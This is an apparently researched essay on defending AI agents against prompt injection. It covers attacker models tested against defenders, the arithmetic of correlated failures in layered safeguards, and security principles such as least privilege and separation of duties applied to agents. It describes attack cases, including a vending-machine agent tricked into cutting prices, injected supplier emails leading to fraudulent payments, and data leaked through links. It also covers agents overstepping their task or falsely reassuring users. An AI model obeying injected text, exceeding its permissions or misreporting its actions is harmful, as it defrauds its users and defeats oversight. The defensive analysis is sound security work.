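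Within a single kind of test, newer models generally resist better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports progress at Anthropic too. The clearest case is the replayed contest attacks, which hardly ever succeed against recent Gemini models or some versions of Claude. But those attacks date from 2025, and developers have had time to learn from them. Argon belongs to the family against which under 1% of the replayed attacks succeed, yet an equally capable attacker beat it in a third of its scenarios.

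### Who has the strongest attacker

A test with a weak attacker can mislead in much the same way as a test with a static one. Kurakin and colleagues would have reported perfect resistance if they had tested Argon only with Flash models. OpenAI found a similar difference between attackers when it set GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

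A developer can use its best model as the attacker and, as OpenAI has pointed out, draw on the target's hidden reasoning. 3.8 Flash broke 8% of the scenarios within 150 tries when it could read Argon's hidden reasoning, and none when it could not. During training, GPT-Red often received data on how likely the defender had been to choose each word, which is far more informative than only the fact that an attack failed.

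Independent researchers have much less to work with. Kurakin and colleagues note that most teams keep their attacking models and code private for fear of misuse, so others cannot rerun the attacks when a new model appears. They found only one attacker that was both open and reproducible, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against a model that was already several releases old. Academics can train attackers and defenders together on a small scale. *SecPO* (2026) describes a method that improves each batch of attacks against the current version of the defender, and needs 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. A well-funded laboratory can afford that, but results at this scale are weak evidence about models the size of Argon or GPT-5.6. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developers' own tests for those models.

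Criminals may not have the strongest attacker models either. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models that are good at hacking are also good at prompt injection, because Argon was also far ahead of the other attackers on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The link is uncertain, since they compared only five models. GLM-5.3 also scored more than twice as high as 3.8 Flash on ExploitBench but was only slightly better at prompt injection. If the link holds, restrictions on hacking ability would also slow prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. The public gets the form with stricter cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to the other.

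Restrictions of this kind give defenders more time. Argon's near-perfect record against weaker models suggests that a defender somewhat more capable than its attackers can be quite secure. But a company may keep using the same model for a year or more while open-weight models improve, and nobody can add restrictions to a model that criminals have already downloaded. Once those models attack as well as Argon does, the 66% figure will be a better guide to Argon's security than the 100% figure.

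Attackers also benefit from practising privately on a copy of the target. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

### OpenAI's flywheel and DeepMind's doubts

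Wallace and colleagues hope they have found a "flywheel" for safety, in which practising against a more robust model helps the next attacker find better attacks, and those attacks make the next model more robust. OpenAI's results so far fit this theory, since GPT-Red's success rate fell with each generation of defender.

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences "should perhaps not rely on model-hardening alone". They argue that as models become more capable, they also get better at writing injections. Google DeepMind (2025) had already warned, when it hardened Gemini 2.5, that no model is completely immune, and had described its goal as making attacks harder and more expensive. By that standard, hardening is clearly worthwhile. It also forces outside attackers to use a frontier model and hundreds of tries, where a cheap model and a handful of tries might once have been enough.

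The companies disagree less than their language suggests. OpenAI also calls robustness "far from solved", and its products have safeguards outside the model. The problem with the flywheel is that attackers eventually get the same advances. OpenAI's test held the attacker fixed while the defenders improved, which was bound to favour the defenders. DeepMind let both improve, and the defenders have gained little on equally capable attackers since 3.7 Flash. But DeepMind tested finished models without retraining them on the attacks it found, and that retraining is supposed to drive the flywheel.

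A better test would be to retrain Argon on the attacks that beat it, build a new attacker of equal ability, and repeat this for several rounds, allowing the same number of tries in each. If resistance to an equal attacker rose from 66% towards 100%, OpenAI's hope would look well founded. If it returned to about 66% each round, more training would only keep the defender from falling behind. Neither team reports results from repeated rounds like these.

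It also matters who looks for attacks, because a loop that improves attackers and defenders together can only train a model against attacks that someone or something has found. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red never considers, and Google still uses specialist human teams to look for new attacks on Gemini in its office software. Until an attack is found, the owner of an agent that can make payments needs some other way to stop a payment when the model is fooled.

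## Whether several layers protect better than one

The usual way to protect an AI agent that can make payments is to surround the model with other safeguards, so that a fraudulent payment goes through only if the model and all the others fail. How much this helps depends more on whether the same attacks get past all of them than on how many there are.

### From trenches to software

In the First World War the French and German armies dug several lines of linked trenches, so that an enemy who broke through the front line would still face others behind it. They called this defence in depth. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the Manhattan Project used similar "lines of defense" at its plutonium reactors, including trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and back-up cooling. A "last ditch" device stood behind the back-up shutdown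 system and would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives.

Civilian reactors now have five levels of defence, set out in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Operators try to prevent faults, control those that occur, contain accidents, limit severe ones and, if all that fails, protect people outside the plant. The report calls the independence of these levels "a key element". It particularly emphasises fires, floods and earthquakes, which can cause an accident and simultaneously disable the equipment for dealing with it.

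According to Teitler's *DeMISTIfying Infosec* (2016), the US National Security Agency was the first to apply layered defence to computer networks. Independence between layers is harder to achieve in a network because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, looks for a weakness that several layers share. Even at nuclear plants, the layers that keep out intruders are less independent than those that prevent accidents. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, points out that physical barriers only detect or delay an intruder, so they all depend on someone responding.

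### The layers of an AI application

An application built on a language model can have five layers of defence. An input filter checks incoming text before the model reads it. A model trained to resist injections may ignore those the filter misses. If the model follows an injection anyway, a permission check can block the resulting action. An output filter checks the reply before the user receives it. Monitoring records what happened, so people or programs can notice an attack and limit the damage.

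A company that counts five layers of defence may have only two or three that could prevent a particular attack, because few attacks have to get past all five. If a stranger's email makes an assistant forward the user's mail, the mail leaves through a tool and may never pass through the filter on replies. If an injection makes the assistant leave a deadline out of a summary, the permission check has no action to refuse. Monitoring often detects an attack only after the damage is done.

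### The arithmetic of shared weaknesses

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three for a common reason, perhaps because the developers trained every layer on the same examples. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but at least 5% of attacks get past all three, which is at least 50 times as many. Adding more layers with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 5%.

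Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection gained by combining AI safety methods in general depends on whether they fail independently. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different circumstances from existing methods to a more reliable one that shares their weaknesses.

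The mathematics for cases between these extremes comes from research on back-up software. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004), it is applied to programs that detect intruders on a network. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses attack x, and let Q_A be its average over all attacks, with θ_B and Q_B defined in the same way for detector B. Even if the two detectors fail independently on each particular attack, their overall chance of both missing the next one is

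P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones B tends to miss, and negative when each detector tends to catch the attacks that the other tends to miss.

Suppose half of all injections arrive by email and half on web pages. Filter A misses 2% of those in emails and 18% of those on web pages, so it misses 10% overall. If filter B has the same miss rates, both filters miss (0.02² + 0.18²)/2, or 1.64% of attacks, compared with 1% if the covariance were zero. If B's rates are reversed, both miss 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%. Two filters with the same average score can therefore work well or badly together. Littlewood and Strigini call the deliberate choice of complementary strengths "tailored diversity", and point out that the two best detectors do not necessarily make the best pair.

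These averages assume a fixed mix of attacks, but the attacker controls the mix. If both filters are weak on web pages, an attacker who uses only web pages succeeds 3.24% of the time, about twice the average. An attacker gains nothing by switching to either route against the complementary pair.

Extra copies of a layer add even less protection. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, each extra server adds work for an attacker who has to guess a separate password for every server, but little for one who finds a defect that all the servers share. They argue that diversity can still help against a deliberate attacker. In experiments with programs written in several versions, the versions often failed on the same inputs, but a system that combined them was still much more reliable on average than a single version.

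### How often real layers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether combining safeguards that check an agent's actions works better than using one. The test used 560 actions that should be blocked, a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if they had failed independently. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either of these judges, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, about what independence predicts.

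Pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same company. An OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model shared about as many of their failures as two Claude models did. Yang could not establish why. Some actions may be hard for any language model to recognise as harmful, but estimates of how much of the overlap this explains ranged from 32% to 62%.

The study also shows that improving one layer may not improve the whole system. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by about a fifth, but the combined system let through exactly as many actions as before, because any panel of three judges already caught every action the new rules caught.

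However, Yang's test had no adaptive attacker. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched, leaving only the judge to stop it. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a collection covering areas they had not been written for, and on another team's collection their failures overlapped considerably more with the judges'. Text-matching rules are useful alongside a judge, but the 1.3% figure is not a reliable guide to how the two would perform against an attacker trying to beat both.

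Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used adaptive attackers, but they tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, and on old, small models. They put seven layers of defence around Vicuna-7B and attacked the whole system. One layer, a classifier that screened prompts and replies, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% by itself. Adding the other six brought the rate to 2%, a difference that could easily be chance. A different attack method succeeded 19% of the time against the classifier alone, so the protection it gave depended on the attacker.

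Without the classifier, the other six layers together let 57% of attacks through, while the best of the six let through 65% by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47% for the combination from tests of each layer alone. Combining the layers therefore helped, but less than half as much as predicted. None of the four pairs they tried did better than its stronger layer alone. Part of the difficulty is that some layers change the text or instructions that later layers receive, so a layer may behave differently in the system than it did alone. Other researchers have defeated whole pipelines of safeguards by attacking them in stages.

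### An output check that never leaked

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports better results for layering. In its April 2026 test, an attacking agent made more than 20,000 attempts to extract three secrets, including an authentication token, from the developer's instructions. The researchers scored each leak from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for other text from the instructions.

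Every defence the researchers tried alone, except the output check, eventually scored at least 0.9. A filter on incoming text lasted 39 rounds of ten attacks, while putting security rules both before and after the user's text lasted 277 rounds. None of these defences had failed completely after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them all look much stronger than they were.

The researchers then combined all these defences, still without the output check. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst leak scored 0.1, too little to include even one secret. Each layer had failed within 300 rounds when used alone, but together they protected the secrets for 500 rounds. This is one of the clearest signs that imperfect layers can protect better together than alone, although it comes from a single configuration on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters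 switched off.

Adding the output check, which is ordinary program code, stopped the remaining leaks. Its perfect record over 15,000 attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the check and the scoring both looked for text from the developer's instructions. The check therefore blocked almost every reply that the scoring could have counted as a leak. Both would have missed a secret that the model paraphrased or encoded, as the researchers acknowledge. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

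An injected prompt cannot make a text comparison ignore a match, but harmful actions need not contain a secret or any forbidden phrase for it to match. An injected instruction might make an agent delete a file, cancel an order or pay a thief, then report to the user that all is well. To catch this, the application needs to check the action itself, including whether the user authorised that payment to that recipient.

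### Checking both the prompt and the reply

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) tests a two-layer defence that does not need a list of secrets. The input layer marks the user's message as data and adds a reminder of the safety rules. The output layer gives the model's reply back to the same model in a fresh conversation, with a prompt to judge whether the reply is harmful. That conversation leaves out the attacker's original message, so the message cannot directly influence the review.

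The defence was tested on two small open-weight models with 300 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which a jailbreak succeeded, using either one fixed prompt or up to ten tries by an attacking model.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten tries | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
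| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest failure rate in every column, but it still failed on nearly half the requests on Qwen. On Llama, its advantage over the reminder alone under adaptive attack could be due to chance. The reviewer's reliability depends on the model doing the reviewing, which may explain part of the difference between Qwen and Llama.

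The output check accounts for most of the layered defence's advantage over a single input defence. With fixed prompts on Qwen, spotlighting alone had a failure rate of 20.3%. Adding the reminder lowered it to 18.3%, and adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues think this is because both input defences depend on the model following an added instruction. They note that 73% of the requests that got past spotlighting under adaptive attack also got past the reminder. The small gain from adding the reminder supports their explanation better than this overlap does, since the reminder failed on 60% of all requests anyway.

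In a test on 100 requests, the model's replies were hidden from the attacker. Against the layered defence on Qwen, the attacker still succeeded on 41, compared with 48 when it could read the replies. Most of its advantage over a fixed prompt came from having more tries. If that holds for other systems, suspending an account after several blocked attempts would help more than hiding the reason for each refusal.

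### What the layers cost

Every layer that can block an attack can also block a legitimate request, and false alarms add up. If five layers each wrongly stop 2% of harmless emails, independently, together they stop 9.6%. If ten of 10,000 emails were hostile, the layers would raise about 960 false alarms to catch at most ten attacks. Anyone reviewing the alarms would soon stop reading carefully.

Layers that make different mistakes block more harmless requests in total than layers that make the same mistakes, because each one blocks some requests that the others would have allowed. Interactions between layers can add further refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers on a model that refused 8 of 100 harmless requests when unprotected. From tests of each layer alone, they expected all seven together to refuse 60, but the combination refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused.

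Bayoumi and colleagues' defence was less disruptive. On harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals like these. The input layer caused most of the unnecessary refusals in the test, but it also provided most of the protection against fixed prompts, so a developer could not drop it without losing that protection.

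The delay was small here because the reviewing model only had to read the reply and produce one word. It grows faster for an agent that takes dozens of steps if another model has to approve each one. Layers that refer doubtful cases to a person also take up that person's time. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a request for human review counted as a success, but 9.8% if it counted as a failure. A company can achieve the lower rate only if it has someone to do the reviewing.

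Several safeguards can fail together when one determines whether the others run. Bayoumi and colleagues first built a version that applied the other safeguards only to prompts that a classifier had flagged as risky, to avoid burdening ordinary users. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, which then reached the model with no protection. Those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

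People can make a similar mistake when they trust layers they have not tested together. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems* describes how the US regulator let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running with known safety problems because an accident seemed unlikely or a back-up system seemed likely to limit the damage. That reasoning would have been sound for either problem by itself, but the plant had more than one. According to the IAEA report, having other defences does not justify running a plant without one of them.

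A developer who leaves an injection vulnerability in an AI agent unfixed because "the filter will catch it" is relying on the same reasoning. To test that assumption, the developer has to attack the complete system, then switch off one layer at a time and repeat the attack.

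## How the security practice of human organisations carries over to AI agents

Companies protected payments with several safeguards long before they used AI agents. Strangers can deceive some employees, and a few employees will steal, so companies divide the work to limit the loss from any one person's mistake or crime. An agent that can be deceived by a stranger's email seems to pose a similar problem. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a review of comments on agent security invited by the US government, found wide agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Some principles need much more adapting than others.

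### A payment request in a firm

Suppose a furniture maker receives an email that appears to come from its timber supplier, asking for £8,400 and giving new bank details. The accounts clerk can enter the invoice in the payments system but can't change a supplier's bank details. The colleague who can change them rings the supplier on the number already on file before doing so. A manager compares the invoice with the purchase order before approving the payment, and at the end of the month a bookkeeper checks all payments against the bank statement. The system records who did each step.

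If a second employee checks with the real supplier before a firm pays, a thief who fools the clerk must also fool that employee to get the money. The firm therefore doesn't need its clerk to spot every fraud.

In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney set out a theory of such controls for computer systems. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their complaint that research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected integrity, which means keeping records correct. Clark and Wilson proposed a policy with three parts. Separation of duties divides a sensitive action between people, an audit trail shows who did what, and "well-formed transactions" let staff change the accounts only through procedures that keep the accounts consistent, so nobody can type in a new balance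 directly.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight design principles for secure computers, because nobody knew how to build one without flaws. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs and users to investigate when something goes wrong. An airline, for example, might let its reservation staff make and cancel bookings but not print passenger lists. A police request for a list would then have to go to a manager.

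The principle works in firms because most jobs change slowly, so someone can work out in advance what a clerk needs. Even so, employees tend to accumulate too much access, though they may never use most of it. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, describes this accumulation as a problem that security staff have fought for decades. It predicts that agents will make the problem worse, because they work faster than people and may try several unexpected routes to a goal.

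Least privilege carries over to agents more directly than the other practices, because it doesn't depend on the worker's judgement. If the agent has no permission to change bank details, the payments system blocks the change, whatever instructions an email contains. Software can also apply the principle more strictly to an agent than to an employee, who keeps the same login for years. The agent can receive a credential that works for one task and expires minutes later.

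Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a month, three of which involve payments. If it always has permission to pay, an injection in any of the 100 could trigger a payment. If it gets that permission only when a task requires it, an injection has to arrive during one of those three payment tasks. An attacker can respond by disguising the injection as an invoice, so the permission should also limit whom the agent can pay.

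Deciding where a task ends is harder. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it in order to keep working. The firm may have approved the supplier and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to sign a new contract. An employee would probably recognise the new commitment and ask first, while conventional software would stop because no rule covered it. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent to its task as well as to certain tools and amounts.

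A payments system can enforce a precise limit such as "pay only invoices that match an open purchase order", but a user who asks an agent to sort out an inbox can't easily provide one. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists among its open questions how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. People buy general-purpose agents largely because they don't want to specify every step, so strict limits remove part of what they are paying for.

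### The confused deputy

Even a program that has only the permissions it needs can misuse them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler kept statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

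The compiler had some authority from Tymshare and some from the user, but could not indicate which it was using. Hardy considered making it refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the list of protected files whenever Tymshare added another. Tymshare then added a command that let the compiler choose between its two sources of authority, but some applications soon needed more than two.

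Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file. Because the user has no ticket for the billing file, the compiler can't write debugging output there on the user's behalf.

An email assistant is in a similar position. The stranger has no authority over the user's mailbox but can influence how the assistant uses the authority the user gave it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security vendor Semgrep, recommends capabilities for agents too. In the furniture maker's case, the accounts system could give the agent a ticket to pay the timber supplier's existing account. The agent then couldn't pay the new account given in the email, because it would have no ticket for that account.

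This works best when ordinary software or the user chooses the ticket. Hardy's compiler used each permission at a fixed point in its code, so a programmer could attach the right ticket there. But an agent's next action depends partly on the text it has just read. If it holds tickets for twenty suppliers, an injection may still cause it to use the wrong one.

Hardy also pointed out that the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare later gave the compiler permission to write to the system directory. Agents can become unsafe in the same way. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only tool a new function that changes records, and advises companies to block that function until someone has reviewed it.

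### Limits on what one agent may combine

If an agent can't reliably avoid using its user's authority to carry out a stranger's wishes, a developer can limit which powers it holds at the same time. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why it is dangerous for an agent to combine exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can hide an injection in the untrusted content that makes the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three powers prevents this kind of theft.

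It is easy to leave a way for data to get out by accident. An agent can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's website or by offering the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the data. Willison also describes a tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that provided all three powers by itself. It could read public messages from strangers, open private projects and publish changes. When a company finds such a weakness in its own product, it usually closes the way out, but nobody does this for users who connect tools from several companies themselves.

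Least privilege alone would still permit the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out whenever a job needed all three, as handling email often does. The trifecta also covers only data theft, so it leaves out attacks such as a hostile page that gets an agent to delete the user's files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

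- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three, Meta requires it to be supervised, either by a human who approves its actions or through some other reliable check. The rule is partly modelled on one for programmers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Those programmers should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, a programming language prone to security errors, and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

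Meta illustrates its rule with three imaginary agents:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How Meta restricts the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Reads the web and has the customer's private details | The customer confirms every booking or payment, and the agent visits only addresses from trusted sources |
| Research assistant | Reads any website, fills in forms and sends requests | It runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins and receives little private information |
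| Internal coding agent | Has access to some live company systems and can change them | Software filters what it reads according to who wrote it |

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule, especially because it covers changes an agent makes as well as data it leaks. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which marked each pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes any sensitive system, private or not. So an agent without that property can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

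Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but developers have to decide which systems count as sensitive. His definition also covers only harm to the agent's own user. An injection could make the research assistant post abuse on someone else's website or send that site thousands of requests, which might not harm the user at all.

The other two pairs also have gaps. Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still give its user false information, which the user may then act on. The coding agent could read a stranger's text if an approved author had pasted it into a file. Because the rule applies to each session separately, starting a new session helps only if the agent doesn't carry hostile text over in its memory.

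Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other safeguards. It also admits that a user may approve a warning without reading it. For agents that need all three properties, security depends heavily on how good the second opinion is.

### Separation of duties

Firms divide a sensitive action between two people so that a second person has to agree to it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle separation of privilege and compared it to the two-key lock on a bank safe-deposit box. If different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock.

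In an accounts department, one clerk may prepare some payments and issue others, as long as she never issues one she prepared. The software has to track who handled each payment, because job titles alone won't show whether two people were involved. Nash and Poland described a widely used commercial product that enforced a sensible policy like this but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's formal rules. A firm can evidently separate duties well without following those rules.

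Separation of duties works against dishonest employees because a thief needs an accomplice, who may refuse or report him. It also works against deception because the second person may be more suspicious or have different information. Neither reason applies if two copies of one model read the same email. The attacker needs no accomplice, and a text that fools the first copy will probably fool the second. Using another company's model may not help much, since Yang found that judges from different companies shared about as many failures as judges from the same company.

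The second check is more independent if it uses different evidence. A few lines of code that compare the account number with the supplier's record can't be manipulated by the email, because the email's text isn't part of their input. If the approving agent reads a note from the first agent explaining why the payment is urgent, the injection may reach both agents.

Agents make it much cheaper to separate reading outside material from taking action. Few firms could afford a clerk whose only job was to open the post, but a firm could easily run two agents for its invoices. One would read them and be unable to pay, and the other would make the payments and never read anything from outside. The first should send the second only a form with fields such as the supplier number and amount, because free text could carry an injection. An attacker might still get a false amount into the form, so the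 software should check it against the purchase order.

A person can give the second approval instead, but NIST warns about fatigue. Criminals who have stolen a password sometimes send the victim one login request after another until the victim approves one just to make the requests stop. Users can fall into the same habit if their agent constantly asks for permission. OpenAI suggests telling the approver what the action will do and where any money or data will go, and asking only when the action is important enough. That threshold is hard to choose because every action below it goes through without a second approval.

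### Audit

Audits in firms work partly by deterrence. A clerk who knows that a bookkeeper will check the accounts is less likely to steal, because she could lose her job or go to prison. When OpenAI compared an agent to a trusted colleague, Willison replied that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because abusing that trust would have social consequences. Nobody can hold an AI system accountable in that way.

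An AI agent has nothing of its own to lose, so the threat of punishment doesn't affect it as it affects an employee. This difference matters less for prompt injection than it might seem, because the threat discourages theft but can't stop a deceived employee who doesn't know she is helping a thief. The threat also makes honest employees more careful. A clerk who could lose her job over a bad payment has a reason to ring the supplier before sending £8,400. An agent lacks that reason, although developers can train it to check large payments.

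OpenAI's guide holds the person or organisation that deployed an agent responsible for the outcome. This benefits OpenAI, which sells agents, but it also means that audits can deter the people who run an agent, because those people can lose their jobs or their money. A manager may hesitate to give an agent access to every account if the records will show that she approved it.

Records also help people find an attack and undo the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "compromise recording". Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily break in, but the owner will notice. They doubted it would work as well in computers, where a skilled intruder can erase the evidence.

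An agent that can edit its own records creates the same problem. The payments system should therefore write the log and keep it where the agent can't change it. Booth and colleagues want agents to record their intent as well as their actions, but intent is much harder to verify. An agent's explanation is weak evidence once an attacker may have influenced the agent. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, a successful attack usually had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply.

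How much a firm can undo depends on the action. It can restore a deleted file from a backup, and a bank may be able to recall a payment if someone reports it quickly, but nobody can make a leaked medical record private again. Responders also have to stop the agent and withdraw its permissions in separate steps. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave another service with a working credential, and that cancelling the credential may not stop work already under way.

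### Agent identity and delegated authority

A log is of little use if it doesn't show whether an action was taken by an agent or by the employee it works for. NIST reports that people commonly share their passwords with agents. The log then records the agent's payments under the employee's name, so she may be blamed for a payment she didn't make or deny one she did. Sharing passwords also defeats separation of duties. If two employees lend their logins to the same agent, the payments system records two names even though one agent prepared and approved the payment.

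Many companies want to give agents their own identities. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) summarises comments sent to NIST. In these comments, the telecoms company Ericsson describes agents as "new insiders", and Okta, which sells login systems, calls them "first-class digital identities".

OpenAI's guide describes how delegation could work. When an employee asks for something, the software creates a task token, a digital record that is tied to the employee and the running agent and states the task's purpose and limits. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one action on one system. That system can then check who asked for the work, which agent is doing it and whether the action is within the task. NIST points to emerging standards that would reduce the authority passed on each time one agent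 hands work to another.

Much of this is still under discussion. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page for the resulting project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, summarises those comments and invites more. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The concept paper limits the first stage to agents that companies run themselves and leaves out unknown agents from elsewhere. Those may be the harder case, because the company receiving them controls neither the agents nor their credentials.

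Good identity records can tie each permission to one agent and one task, so a firm can withdraw that permission without locking out the employee. They would not stop prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has valid credentials and is still working for the employee named in the log. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that US federal guidance on security incidents does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

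### The same payment with an agent

Suppose the furniture maker's owner gives an agent her own login and asks it to deal with the invoices. The email from the false timber supplier contains an instruction to update the bank details and pay at once. The agent can read the email, change the details, and approve and send the payment. One successful injection therefore bypasses every check the original firm made before paying, and the payment is logged under the owner's name.

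Now suppose the agent has its own identity and can pay only invoices that match an open purchase order, using accounts already on file. If the agent follows the injected instruction, the payments system blocks both the change of bank details and the payment to the new account. A request for new details goes to an employee, who rings the supplier. The system holds any payment above £5,000 until a manager has seen the amount and the destination.

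These controls still leave openings. A dishonest supplier already on file could use an injection to get the agent to pay for goods that haven't arrived. If each payment were £4,900, none would go to the manager for approval, and ten of them would cost the firm £49,000. A clerk might question the payments after the third, but an agent could send all ten within seconds. A combined limit of £10,000 a day would stop the agent after two payments.

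The agent could also mislead the owner. If it tells her that the supplier has confirmed the new account, she may believe it more readily than she would have believed the original email. She might then change the details herself, using her own login. Phoning the supplier also protects against this, but only if staff call even when the agent says everything is in order.

### Gullible employees or untrusted programs

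These controls draw on two views of an agent, as an employee who is helpful but easily fooled and as an untrusted program that could do anything its permissions allow.

Treating an agent as an employee has some advantages. As with employees, people give agents instructions in ordinary language and expect them to handle unforeseen cases and ask when unsure. OpenAI recommends assessing an agent's risks as if it were an actor within the company, because assessors who treat it as just another online service can miss what it might decide to do.

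Employers usually give staff more freedom as they prove reliable, because a clerk who has been careful for years will probably stay careful. This works less well for agents. An agent's good record may mean only that no skilled attacker has tried yet, and its developer may replace the underlying model at any time. OpenAI advises companies to expand an agent's powers as they gather evidence that its limits work, which is a better test than whether the agent has behaved well so far.

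The idea of an untrusted program predates AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Confinement suits an agent that has just read a stranger's email, since the agent may now be following the stranger's instructions. In one respect an agent deserves even less trust than a borrowed program, because nobody can inspect a large language model line by line. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted security mechanisms to be small enough for people to inspect that way, so ordinary software outside the model needs to enforce the limits.

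But confinement can't determine whether a permitted action is the right one. In OpenAI's example, the payments system might allow the subscription renewal, and only some understanding of the task would show that the agent should ask first. Thinking of the agent as an employee therefore helps a firm decide when the agent should consult someone and who is responsible for its work. It is safer to treat the agent as an untrusted program when deciding what it can do without asking, because the firm then bases permissions on the most hostile text the agent might read instead of on its usual behaviour.

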